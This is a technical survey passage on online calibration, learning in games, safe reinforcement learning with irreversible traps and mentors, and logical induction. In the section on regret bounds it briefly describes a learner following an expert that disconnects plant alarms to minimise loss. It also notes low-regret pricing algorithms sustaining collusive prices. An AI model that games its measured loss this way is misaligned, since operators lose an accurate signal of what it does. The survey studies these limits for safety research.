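Forecasting is much harder when there are many possible outcomes. For d outcomes, Foster and Vohra's approach takes about (1/ε)^d rounds to reduce the average error to ε. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) lowered this to about d^(1/ε²), and *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) lowered it to d^O(1/ε). For 1,000 outcomes and an error of 0.1, with all unspecified constants set to 1, these figures are 10¹⁰⁰⁰, 10³⁰⁰ and 10³⁰ rounds.

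Each day, Fishelson and Mohri's forecaster calculates a weighted average of all past outcomes, giving the latest a weight of 1, the one before it 1/3, then 1/5 and so on. It then announces one of the averages it has calculated so far, chosen at random using the same weights by age. Peng's forecaster also needs little computation, about d·log(1/ε) steps a day. Hedge needed a reasonable number of rounds, but the computation in each could be impossible. With these forecasters the difficulty is the number of rounds, and a faster computer cannot help because they have to wait for the outcomes.

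The number of rounds cannot fall much further if high accuracy is required. Peng proves that at least about d^(log(1/ε)) rounds are necessary. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) proves that the number needed grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε when d is large enough.

An earlier result seemed to rule out efficient forecasters altogether. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, consider weak calibration, which pools similar forecasts smoothly and which a deterministic forecaster can therefore achieve. They use such a forecaster to find a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game:

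1. The forecaster predicts the moves of both players.
2. Each player makes a nearly best response to the forecast of the other player's move.
3. The forecaster observes these moves and updates its forecast.
4. Since the forecasts have to match what the players do, a forecast from a randomly chosen round is probably close to the players' best responses to it. Those responses are then an approximate Nash equilibrium.

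If the total time were polynomial in both d and 1/ε, the method would solve every problem in PPAD in randomised polynomial time. Peng's algorithm does not contradict this, because its forecasts are random and its running time is polynomial in d only when ε is fixed.

Checking a forecaster's calibration can also be hard. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to calculate how far a predictor is from the nearest calibrated one. A calibrated predictor close to the original is evidence that the distance is small, but there is no known short proof that none is nearby.

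### Several learners

Regret bounds also predict what happens when agents learn from playing against each other. Suppose two controllers share a power line that can supply only one pump. A controller that runs its pump alone earns 10, one that waits earns 0, and if both run, each loses 20. If a coin toss decides who runs, each earns 5 on average. Neither gains by disobeying the toss, since running out of turn loses 20, so this arrangement is a correlated equilibrium. If they randomise independently instead, then in the only symmetric Nash equilibrium each runs with probability 1/3 and earns 0 on average.

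| Equilibrium | What no player could gain by doing | What learners need to reach it | Time to compute one from a full payoff table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse correlated | Ignoring the recommendations and always playing one action | Low external regret | Polynomial |
| Correlated | Replacing each recommended action with another | Low swap regret | Polynomial |
| Nash (players randomise independently) | Switching to another strategy | No efficient method is known for all games | PPAD-complete problem |

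Learners reach the first two kinds of equilibrium in the sense that the record of their joint play over all rounds comes close to one. They do not need to know each other's payoffs. For example, if two players with 1,000 actions each use Hedge and payoffs range from 0 to 1, about 1,400 rounds are enough for a coarse correlated equilibrium in which neither could gain more than 0.05.

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but finding one can be hard. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for two players. With three players, exact equilibria can involve irrational probabilities, and *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) cites a proof that finding one is complete for FIXP, a class of problems about exact fixed points. Equilibria are easier to find in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, because the average strategies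 of low-regret learners approach a Nash equilibrium in these games.

Settling for an approximate equilibrium helps only a little. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, the best polynomial-time algorithm for two players and payoffs between 0 and 1 guarantees an error of about 0.31, meaning that neither player could gain more than that by switching strategies. The same paper proves, assuming ETH for PPAD, that for any error below 1 there is a number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee that error. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich 2026) shows that a 2003 method, which takes about N^(log N/ε²) steps to reach error ε with two players, is close to the best possible. This proof also assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which OpenAI reported proving in a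 2026 preprint.

Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium can take far more communication than finding an approximate correlated equilibrium, and this result does not depend on any unproved assumption. If two players each know only their own payoffs, they have to exchange nearly N² bits to find a sufficiently good approximate Nash equilibrium, but Peng and Rubinstein's learners find an approximate correlated equilibrium with (log N)^O(1/ε) bits.

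In games with very large sets of strategies, correlated equilibria are not always easier to compute than Nash equilibria. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves this for two-player games where each player chooses d numbers between 0 and 1. Finding a correlated equilibrium in these games is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium if the permitted error shrinks like a power of 1/d and the answer must be a list of polynomial length. If the permitted error is fixed, the 2023 swap-regret algorithms still run in polynomial time in many large games, including games like poker where players take turns and have hidden information.

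A theorem that assumes agents will play a Nash equilibrium therefore assumes more than feasible learners can guarantee in general. A theorem about all coarse correlated equilibria would cover these learners, but it has to allow for more kinds of behavior. Anagnostides and colleagues note, for instance, that pricing algorithms with low external regret can still keep prices at collusive levels. Peng and Rubinstein cite proofs that an opponent who knows how a simple low-regret learner works can manipulate it. Low swap regret protects against this. In the long run, the opponent gets no more than it could by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the learner respond as well as possible.

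### What low regret does not promise

Regret depends on the comparison class, so if every expert in the class floods the plant, an agent with no regret floods it too. No useful bound exists if the class includes every way of switching between experts. For example, suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two experts loses 1. Any agent loses in half the rounds on average, but switching at the right moments would avoid every loss.

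The bound also holds regardless of what the losses measure. If a plant's operators define loss as the number of alarms, an expert that disconnects the alarms has a loss of 0, and Hedge will soon follow it almost all the time. For alignment, a regret bound is therefore useful only to the extent that the loss function measures what the operators want.

Regret bounds also guarantee less when the agent's actions affect its later losses. Attias and colleagues define regret against an adversary that reacts by comparing the agent with the best expert on the sequence that actually occurred. This comparison leaves out how the sequence would have changed if the agent had acted differently.

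An agent plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who plays tit for tat. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent always defects, it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Always cooperating would have earned only 3 against the moves the opponent actually made, so the agent has no external regret and no swap regret. But if the agent had cooperated from the start, the opponent would have cooperated too, and the agent would have earned 300. Hedge learns to defect in this game because defecting earns more against any given move.

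The same problem makes regret a poor measure of safety in environments with traps. If a controller floods the plant in the first hour and then loses 1 in every later hour whatever it does, its regret is at most 1.

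## Learning guarantees when mistakes cannot be undone

A stricter definition of regret counts the lasting damage from a flooded plant by comparing the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have earned from the same starting point. After a flood, this regret includes everything the agent could have earned in a dry plant. No algorithm can keep it low in every environment with traps, which are states from which the agent can never regain the reward it has lost.

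### Two doors

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors it cannot tell apart, then spend T steps in the room behind the one it picks. One room gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other gives 0, and neither has an exit.

If the agent picks the left door with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p)T when the left door is the good one and pT when the right door is. The average of the two is T/2, whatever p is. Unlimited computing power does not help, because the agent cannot calculate which door is good. A prior reduces expected regret only by a constant factor. If the left door is the good one in 90% of such buildings, an agent that always picks the left door still has an expected regret of T/10.

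*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Most regret bounds for reinforcement learning avoid it by assuming that the agent can recover from any error. Some assume that the agent can get from every state to every other. Others return the agent to the start after each episode, so choosing the wrong door wastes at most one episode. Still others ignore the lasting effects of past errors, as ordinary regret does. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with low regret under such assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter. Entering a trap does no harm in a simulator, but it can in surgery.

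### Exploring until destroyed

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard than low regret. It requires only that the agent eventually does as well as is still possible from its current situation, so even an agent in a trap can meet it. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that this standard is dangerous too. It proves that, under certain assumptions, if an agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, then any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, with probability 1. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally be able to destroy itself.

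The proof shows that the agent must try everything:

1. Suppose the agent has repeated chances to open a certain valve for an hour, but does so only ten times.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh time, then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it never opens the valve an eleventh time in the second one either. It therefore keeps missing the maximum reward there, which contradicts asymptotic optimality.
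4. The agent must therefore open the valve again and again. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%.

Step 3 requires that the real environment does not already give nearly maximal reward forever. Step 4 requires that the agent keeps meeting recognisable situations in which some fixed, computable course of action would destroy it with at least a certain probability. The theorem does not apply to agents whose guarantee covers a narrower class of environments, and it does not estimate how long the agent will last.

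Cohen and colleagues' result applies to Thompson sampling, which can free an agent from a dogmatic prior. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring, which they consider reasonable given their result.

### Letting a mentor act

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand a decision to a mentor, who acts in its place while the agent observes. Kosoy gives the agent a finite list of N hypotheses. Each consists of an MDP and a description of how the mentor behaves in it. The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take an optimal action with probability above some ε in every state, but may otherwise act at random. The agent then works as follows:

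1. It picks a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy for it for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. If not, the agent delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

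The agent delegates only when the remaining hypotheses differ about what the mentor might do, so it expects to learn something each time. Kosoy shows that the expected information gain per delegation is at least of order ηε. Since the agent starts with an uncertainty of ln N, it delegates at most about ln N/(ηε) times. As long as it has not dropped the true hypothesis, its own actions are safe, and a standard regret analysis covers the remaining errors.

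If the agent's discount factor is γ, it effectively plans over h = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Its regret is of order h^(3/4), and it delegates about h^(1/4) times. For h = 10⁸, ignoring constants, the regret is a million and the agent delegates 100 times. But the constants are large. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, ε is 0.1, and a recoverable error loses about nine steps' reward. Even with Kosoy's unspecified constant set to 1, h must exceed 276 million for the regret bound to be below h, the most an agent could lose.

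The computation at each step grows in proportion to N, so the method is efficient for a short list of hypotheses but not for a list of 2¹⁰⁰.

At the two doors, this agent delegates once to the mentor, who opens the good door, so the agent loses nothing. If the agent instead uses one step to ask which door is better, a truthful answer reduces its expected regret from T/2 to 1, however large T is.

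### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's method needs a finite set of states, but an agent in the real world rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes each situation by n numbers and assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent can ask a mentor what to do, and gets no other feedback. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps, minus its own.

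Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that even if an agent can apply what it learns to similar situations, its worst-case regret approaches 1 when it asks a mentor for help in a vanishing share of steps. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section, but its chance of causing a catastrophe rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the correct action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while a mentor who knows the correct action in every section is always safe.

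A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where errors are recoverable. One sufficient condition is that the class has finite Littlestone dimension. The agent predicts the mentor's actions with a version of Hedge and learns from questions it asks the mentor at random times. It also asks whenever the mentor has not already recommended its intended action in a similar situation. Hedge limits how often the agent acts differently from the mentor, and the similarity check limits the harm each time it does.

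Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, an agent that asks T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions over T steps has regret, or extra risk, of at most T^(−1/(2n+1)). For a million steps and n = 1, that is 100,000 questions and a regret bound of 0.01. For n = 10, the agent asks 720,000 questions, which is a question on most steps, and the bound is still 0.52.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the method to agents that must also earn reward in an MDP with traps. If the agent's extra risk over the whole run is at most R, it visits nearly the same states as the mentor would, and its total reward is at most (T + 1)R below the mentor's. Regret and the number of questions both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For T = 1,000,000 steps, this is about 32,000 when n = 1 and about 530,000 when n = 10. The number of questions grows quickly with n because the agent has to cover an n-dimensional space with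 examples.

Neither paper provides an efficient algorithm for general policy classes. Both methods keep a weight for every policy in a finite set that approximates the class. For a Littlestone dimension of 10 and a million steps, the 2024 paper's bound on the size of this set is about 2 × 10⁵⁴. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, but reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is an open problem.

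In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no mentor but can safely do nothing. At each step the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy that works well in familiar situations. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large. Similar situations have similar rewards. If the situations come from a fixed distribution, a cautious agent's average regret approaches zero without asking a mentor anything, though the regret bound grows exponentially with n.

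Caution cannot help if every situation is too unfamiliar. Suppose committing either always earns a reward of 1 or always loses T − 1, and the agent cannot tell which. An agent that never commits forgoes T in the first case, and one that commits even once loses at least T − 1 in the second. Its average loss over the two cases is therefore at least about T/2, as with the doors.

### Assuming the worst

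Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent, Mentee, which defers to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from doing so. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring approaches zero. In a 10-by-10 grid world with traps, Mentee deferred in about 7% of steps and earned more reward than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents. Only its exploration is safe, so it can still enter a trap if it wrongly believes that an action is good.

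The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) guards against such errors. It collects world-models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β, say 99%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models. It tends to defer to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than this value, and always defers when the value is 0.

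Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if its designers cannot define that event. For any event E, such as a flood, the agent's prior includes a model that matches the true environment until E happens and then gives no reward. As with the dogmatic prior, no evidence can count against this model until then. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, and any action that would cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The probability that the agent is the first to cause E is at most

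(1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and c is the weight of the model with the flood relative to it. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and c is 2⁻²⁰, keeping this probability below 1% requires 1 − β to be less than 10⁻³⁸. If the agent first watches the mentor until w has risen to ½, about 5 × 10⁻⁹ is enough.

This agent also eventually matches or exceeds the mentor, and its probability of deferring approaches zero, but there is no bound on how long this takes or how many times it defers. Cohen and Hutter have no tractable algorithm except for very simple sets of models. They hope that approximations will preserve the results, but a crude approximation can remove the protection. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that a planner cannot avoid irreversible outcomes given only the average next state for each action. For example,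 one setting might always give a pressure of 5, while another gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. Both average 5, but if a pressure of 10 bursts the pipe, the second setting is much riskier.

Pessimism can also help when none of the agent's models is fully correct, as is likely when the world is far more complex than the agent. Appel and Kosoy (2025) develop this idea in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, part of a research programme that Kosoy calls infra-Bayesianism. Each of their models assigns a set of probability distributions to every action. The environment may follow any distribution in the set, and which one can depend on the agent's past behavior. A model might specify how pumps wear but allow any pattern of demand for water. The agent's regret is the reward that the best policy would guarantee under a true model, minus the reward the agent receives.

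The agent makes its predictions through an imaginary betting market with one bettor for each model. A bettor with a true model profits whenever the market's predictions are far from that model. Because the bettors' total wealth is constant, this cannot go on for long, so the total prediction error is limited. Another bettor profits if the market overestimates rewards. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, and total rewards of at most about 1 per episode, the regret is

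√(H²S³AT)

apart from logarithmic factors. For ten steps, ten states, two actions and 100 million episodes, this averages 0.045 per episode.

The agent asks no questions and needs no mentor, but the algorithm is not efficient. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy called it an open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret that grows like √T in this setting. Their bound also does not solve the problem of permanent traps, because each episode starts afresh. If a flood could carry over into later episodes, a true model would have to allow for a flooded plant in every episode. The best guaranteed reward would then be at most what a flooded plant can earn.

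### When the mentor is wrong

Guarantees that depend on a mentor are only as good as the mentor. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the whole run, an agent with no regret in the sense of Plaut and colleagues may have the same chance. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

At the two doors, an agent that follows a mentor who is right 90% of the time has an expected regret of about T/10, which is again linear in T. Asking several mentors helps if their errors are independent. When T is a million, following the majority of 45 such mentors reduces the expected loss from picking the wrong door to less than 1. Asking one mentor 45 times may not help, because the mentor may repeat the same mistake.

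A mentor's error can also mislead the agent later. Suppose a shortcut floods the plant 1% of the time, and the mentor in Kosoy's scheme takes it once without harm. The agent then rejects every hypothesis in which the shortcut is unsafe, because under those hypotheses the mentor would never take it. It may then take the shortcut itself, and after 100 uses the chance of at least one flood is 63%. Similarly, Cohen and Hutter's theorem no longer limits the agent's chance of causing an event once the mentor has caused it.

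Even a mentor who makes no mistakes has limited time. If a controller acts once a second for a million seconds and asks 100,000 questions that each take a minute to answer, answering them takes six people working around the clock.

The mentor may also be unable to judge what the agent proposes. Cohen and colleagues argue that people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because these are complex and unfamiliar, and would not recognise the danger if an agent suggested one. A person who demonstrates tasks safely can therefore still approve a dangerous plan. Debate between AI systems might help a weaker judge to assess such plans. Demonstrations avoid the need for this assessment, but the agent then has to learn from actions that the mentor would have thought of.

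## Logical induction and other guarantees in the limit

An agent can be uncertain about things it could work out by thinking for longer. A controller may have a valve's program in memory but not know its output, because running the program would take a week. Until the run finishes, the controller needs a probability for each possible output, but the laws of probability allow only 0 or 1.

### Logical omniscience

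Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for the requirement that a reasoner be certain of every theorem. The requirement follows from the rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Every statement implies every theorem, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2.

I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950, and the statistician Leonard Savage discussed it in 1967 using bets on distant digits of π. The same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed applying the rule only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. His proposal leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof.

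The standard defence of the laws of probability is Bruno de Finetti's 1937 argument that someone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker can also win for certain by knowing a single logical fact that the other person does not. If you sell a ticket for 10 cents that pays $1 if a particular digit of pi is 7, a bookmaker who has already computed the digit cannot lose. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a weaker form of the betting argument, which requires only that no bookmaker working in polynomial time can win an unlimited amount at limited risk.

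### A market in sentences

In logical induction, a reasoner's probabilities are prices. On day n the reasoner buys and sells shares in any mathematical sentence φ at a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1, and a share is worth $1 if φ is true. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process outputs theorems. On day n these might be all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, with proofs of at most n characters.

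A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy on each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy specifies how many shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices through day n.

To value shares in open questions, Garrabrant and colleagues use possible worlds. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with the theorems published so far. If Tᵢ stands for the trades on day i, a trader exploits the market if the set of values

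{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W a world still possible on day n }

is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a computable market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked less than $5 and gains another 50 cents every day from then on, so it exploits the market.

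A simpler rule, paying out only when a proof appears, would make prices probabilities of provability, as *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a sentence, shares in it and in its negation would both be worthless, although one of the two must be true. Valuing shares in each possible world avoids this. For example, suppose the axioms settle neither φ nor ψ, but prove that at least one of them is true. Ten shares in φ at 20 cents each and ten in ψ at 30 cents each cost $5 in total. Once that proof appears, the 20 shares are together worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

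### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm has to find prices that protect the market from infinitely many traders. Each day it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list that contains every polynomial-time trader.
2. It makes a copy of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down a copy's trades whenever they could lose more than its budget.
3. It adds up the trades of all copies, giving trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The total behaves like the trades of a single combined trader.
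4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day in any world.

Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because every continuous function from a cube to itself has a fixed point, which is a point the function maps to itself. The function here raises each price by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping the price between $0 and $1. At a fixed point, the combined trader buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it cannot gain.

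Suppose one trader, with a weight of ½, buys 0.6 − p shares at price p, selling if p is above 0.6. Another, with a weight of ¼, buys 0.9 − p shares. After weighting, they buy a total of 0.525 − 0.75p shares, which is zero at a price of 0.70. This price is the weighted average of the two traders' valuations, 0.6 and 0.9.

The combined trader gains less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1 over all days. After weighting, the copies can lose at most $2 in total, so if any trader could win without limit, the combined trader would too. Since its gains are bounded, no trader exploits the market.

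Strategies have to be continuous because some sentences are about the market itself, such as "my price on day n is below 50 cents". If traders could buy this sentence at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, they would trade at any price. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must make no trade at some price in between. For a sequence of such sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 50 cents, and no polynomial-time trader can profit by predicting which side of 50 cents it will fall on.

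### The history of one digit

Let A(n) be the Ackermann function with both inputs equal to n. It grows so fast that A(4) has more digits than there are atoms in the visible universe. Let φₙ be the sentence "digit number A(n) of π is a 7". These sentences are quick to write down, but nobody knows a fast way to check them. The price of one of them, φ₁₀₀₀, might develop as follows:

1. The price is 0 until some trader on the list trades in the sentence.
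2. Traders who know little about π start to trade, and the price can be anything.
3. By day 1,000, the price may be close to 10 cents. Suppose a tenth of these digits are 7s, and no method available to traders picks out a group with a different share. A trader who buys φₙ on day n whenever it costs less than 9 cents would then gain at least a cent per share on average. The price of φₙ on day n must therefore approach 10 cents as n grows.
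4. Much later, the deductive process publishes the digit. If it is a 7, anyone who buys a share for less than $1 makes a certain profit, so the price approaches $1.

The guarantee of a 10-cent price applies to the sequence as a whole, so φ₁₀₀₀ may be one of finitely many exceptions. The price of φ₁₀₀₀ itself is guaranteed to converge to $1, but with no deadline, so it could still be 10 cents a million days after the proof.

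### The main theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues derive all of the following properties from the single requirement that no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. A "fast sequence" is a list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … for which a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n, however long φₙ takes to prove.

| Property | Applies to | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Every sentence φ | Pₙ(φ) approaches a limit P∞(φ) |
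| Coherence in the limit | All sentences together | The limits obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute |
| Timely learning | Every fast sequence of theorems | For every ε > 0 there is an N such that Pₙ(φₙ) > 1 − ε for all n > N |
| Calibration | Every fast sequence of sentences that the axioms settle, and every price range from a to b | If Pₙ(φₙ) keeps returning to the range, and the share of true sentences among those priced in it converges, the limit is between a and b |
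| Self-trust | Every fast sequence, and every rule f that picks a later day and is quick to compute | The difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and the price the inductor expects on day f(n) approaches 0 |

Each proof describes a trader that would exploit any market without the property. For instance, if a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could gain 20 cents on every swing, so prices must converge.

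Timely learning means that the inductor can assign high probability to true statements before they are proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof covers all inputs, and checking input n takes 2ⁿ days. The inductor still learns to assign high probability by day n to the statement that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2.

The calibration theorem is weaker than the bounds for online forecasters, which limit the error after T rounds. For example, suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each group is assigned its own distant digit of π. All the sentences in a group are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict these digits should give every sentence a probability of 50%. But if the group of 1,000 turns out to be true, at least 90% of the sentences so far were true. The share of true sentences may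 never converge, and in that case the theorem guarantees only that the share comes arbitrarily close to the predicted range infinitely often.

Self-trust rules out predictable changes in the inductor's prices. If the inductor expects a price of 95 cents next month, today's price should already be about 95 cents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests applying the same method to sentences about other agents, so that an agent can assign a probability to its opponent cooperating while it is still looking for a proof.

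The limiting probabilities also apply to ordinary prediction. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the work, states that they give every string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the weight that Solomonoff's prior gives it. No program can compute that prior, but a logical inductor's probabilities approach ones that meet this bound, though its output doesn't show how close they are.

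### Running time and rates of convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues do not state a running time for their algorithm, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. The algorithm tries one set of prices after another. For 100 sentences priced in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰⁰ sets, and checking one can involve 2¹⁰⁰ worlds. The algorithm also cannot direct its computation to the sentence that a decision depends on.

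As with limit-computable versions of AIXI, no program can compute a sufficient waiting time, which here means a day after which a given theorem's price stays within ε of $1. Otherwise, we could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches in parallel. One would look for a proof, and the other for a margin ε and a day after the deadline computed for ε when the price is more than ε below $1. If the sentence is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search succeeds once ε is small enough.

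The construction does limit each trader's winnings. Since the combined trader gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2 after weighting, trader k with budget b can win at most 3·2^(k+b) dollars. For trader 100 with a budget of $1, the limit is about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars, so that trader could gain $1 a day from the same mistake for far longer than the universe has existed.

### Agents that test promises

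A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) argues that picking the action with the highest expected utility under these probabilities does not work, because it is difficult to say what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The paper's theory uses only the rewards an agent actually receives.

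In each round t, the agent chooses an option, announces an estimate eₜ of its reward and receives a reward rₜ, both between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. A bounded rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- No overestimation: the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds is at most 0 in the limit.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the sum of rₜ − hₜ over those tests must fall without limit, as measured in the rounds where the agent rejects it.

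Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.6, and the other gives a reward equal to an unpredictable binary digit of π. A hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a reward of 0.6 is always right, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate of its own reward must then be at least 0.6, and because the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 0.6. The second option gives only 0.5 on average, so the share of rounds in which the agent chooses it must shrink to zero.

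Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to its balance. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 and earns 0.5 loses 0.4 each time it wins. Small allowances let every hypothesis try again, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

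If each hypothesis needs on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs g(t)·q(t) steps, where q can grow as slowly as the designer likes. If the agent infinitely often faces a real choice with an estimate below 1, g(t) steps are not enough. If the agent ran in g(t) steps, a hypothesis could simulate it, recommend a different option each time and promise more than the agent's estimate. The agent would never test that hypothesis, which would violate coverage.

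Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fast program can identify an option worth at least Lₜ in each round, then in the limit the agent's average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. The same holds for options with unpredictable rewards, with their mean in place of Lₜ. The guarantee covers a choice in which option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice and then prefer the other option, which is a contradiction, whereas the bounded agent learns to take A.

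Another theorem concerns two such agents that play each other repeatedly, each trying to maximise only its current reward. They can settle, at least approximately, on any pattern of joint play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with one fixed move. In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, defecting guarantees 1, so the agents could settle on cooperating and earn 3 each, or on a pattern that earns one of them 4 and the other 1.5. Oesterheld and colleagues present the theory as a foundation for game theory, but as mutual cooperation shows, the agents' play need not be a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. They leave open whether play converges to equilibria in which players randomise.

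Where mistakes are permanent, coverage is dangerous for the same reason that asymptotic optimality is. A single test lowers a hypothesis's record by at most 1, so if a hypothesis keeps promising too much, the agent must test it infinitely often, even if each test might flood the plant.

### Estimates from a fixed amount of computation

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, instead considers problems drawn from a known distribution. An estimator gives an expected value for an answer it has no time to compute. It is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a noticeably smaller mean squared error. For example, if the question is whether a digit is a 7, and a tenth of the digits are 7s but nobody can predict which, always answering 0.1 has an error of 0.09, compared with 0.1 for always answering 0. Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist in some settings and behave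 much like ordinary probabilities. The guarantee applies to the average error over the distribution. It is asymptotic too, because the margin by which another estimator could do better vanishes only as the problems get larger.

In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether mathematicians' heuristic arguments, which make a result plausible without proving it, could be formalised. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center, contrasts this approach with logical induction. A logical inductor gives more weight to methods that have worked well before, whereas a heuristic estimator would work deductively from arguments about the quantity it estimates.

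The 3-SAT formula used earlier has three conditions, each of which holds for 7/8 of all assignments. If we presume the conditions are independent, we estimate that (7/8)³, or about 67%, of assignments satisfy the formula. A further argument shows that no assignment fails two conditions at once, which corrects the estimate to the exact value, 1 − 3/8 = 62.5%. The hope is that an estimator could improve in this way with every argument it receives, but in 2024 a general estimator of this kind was still hypothetical.

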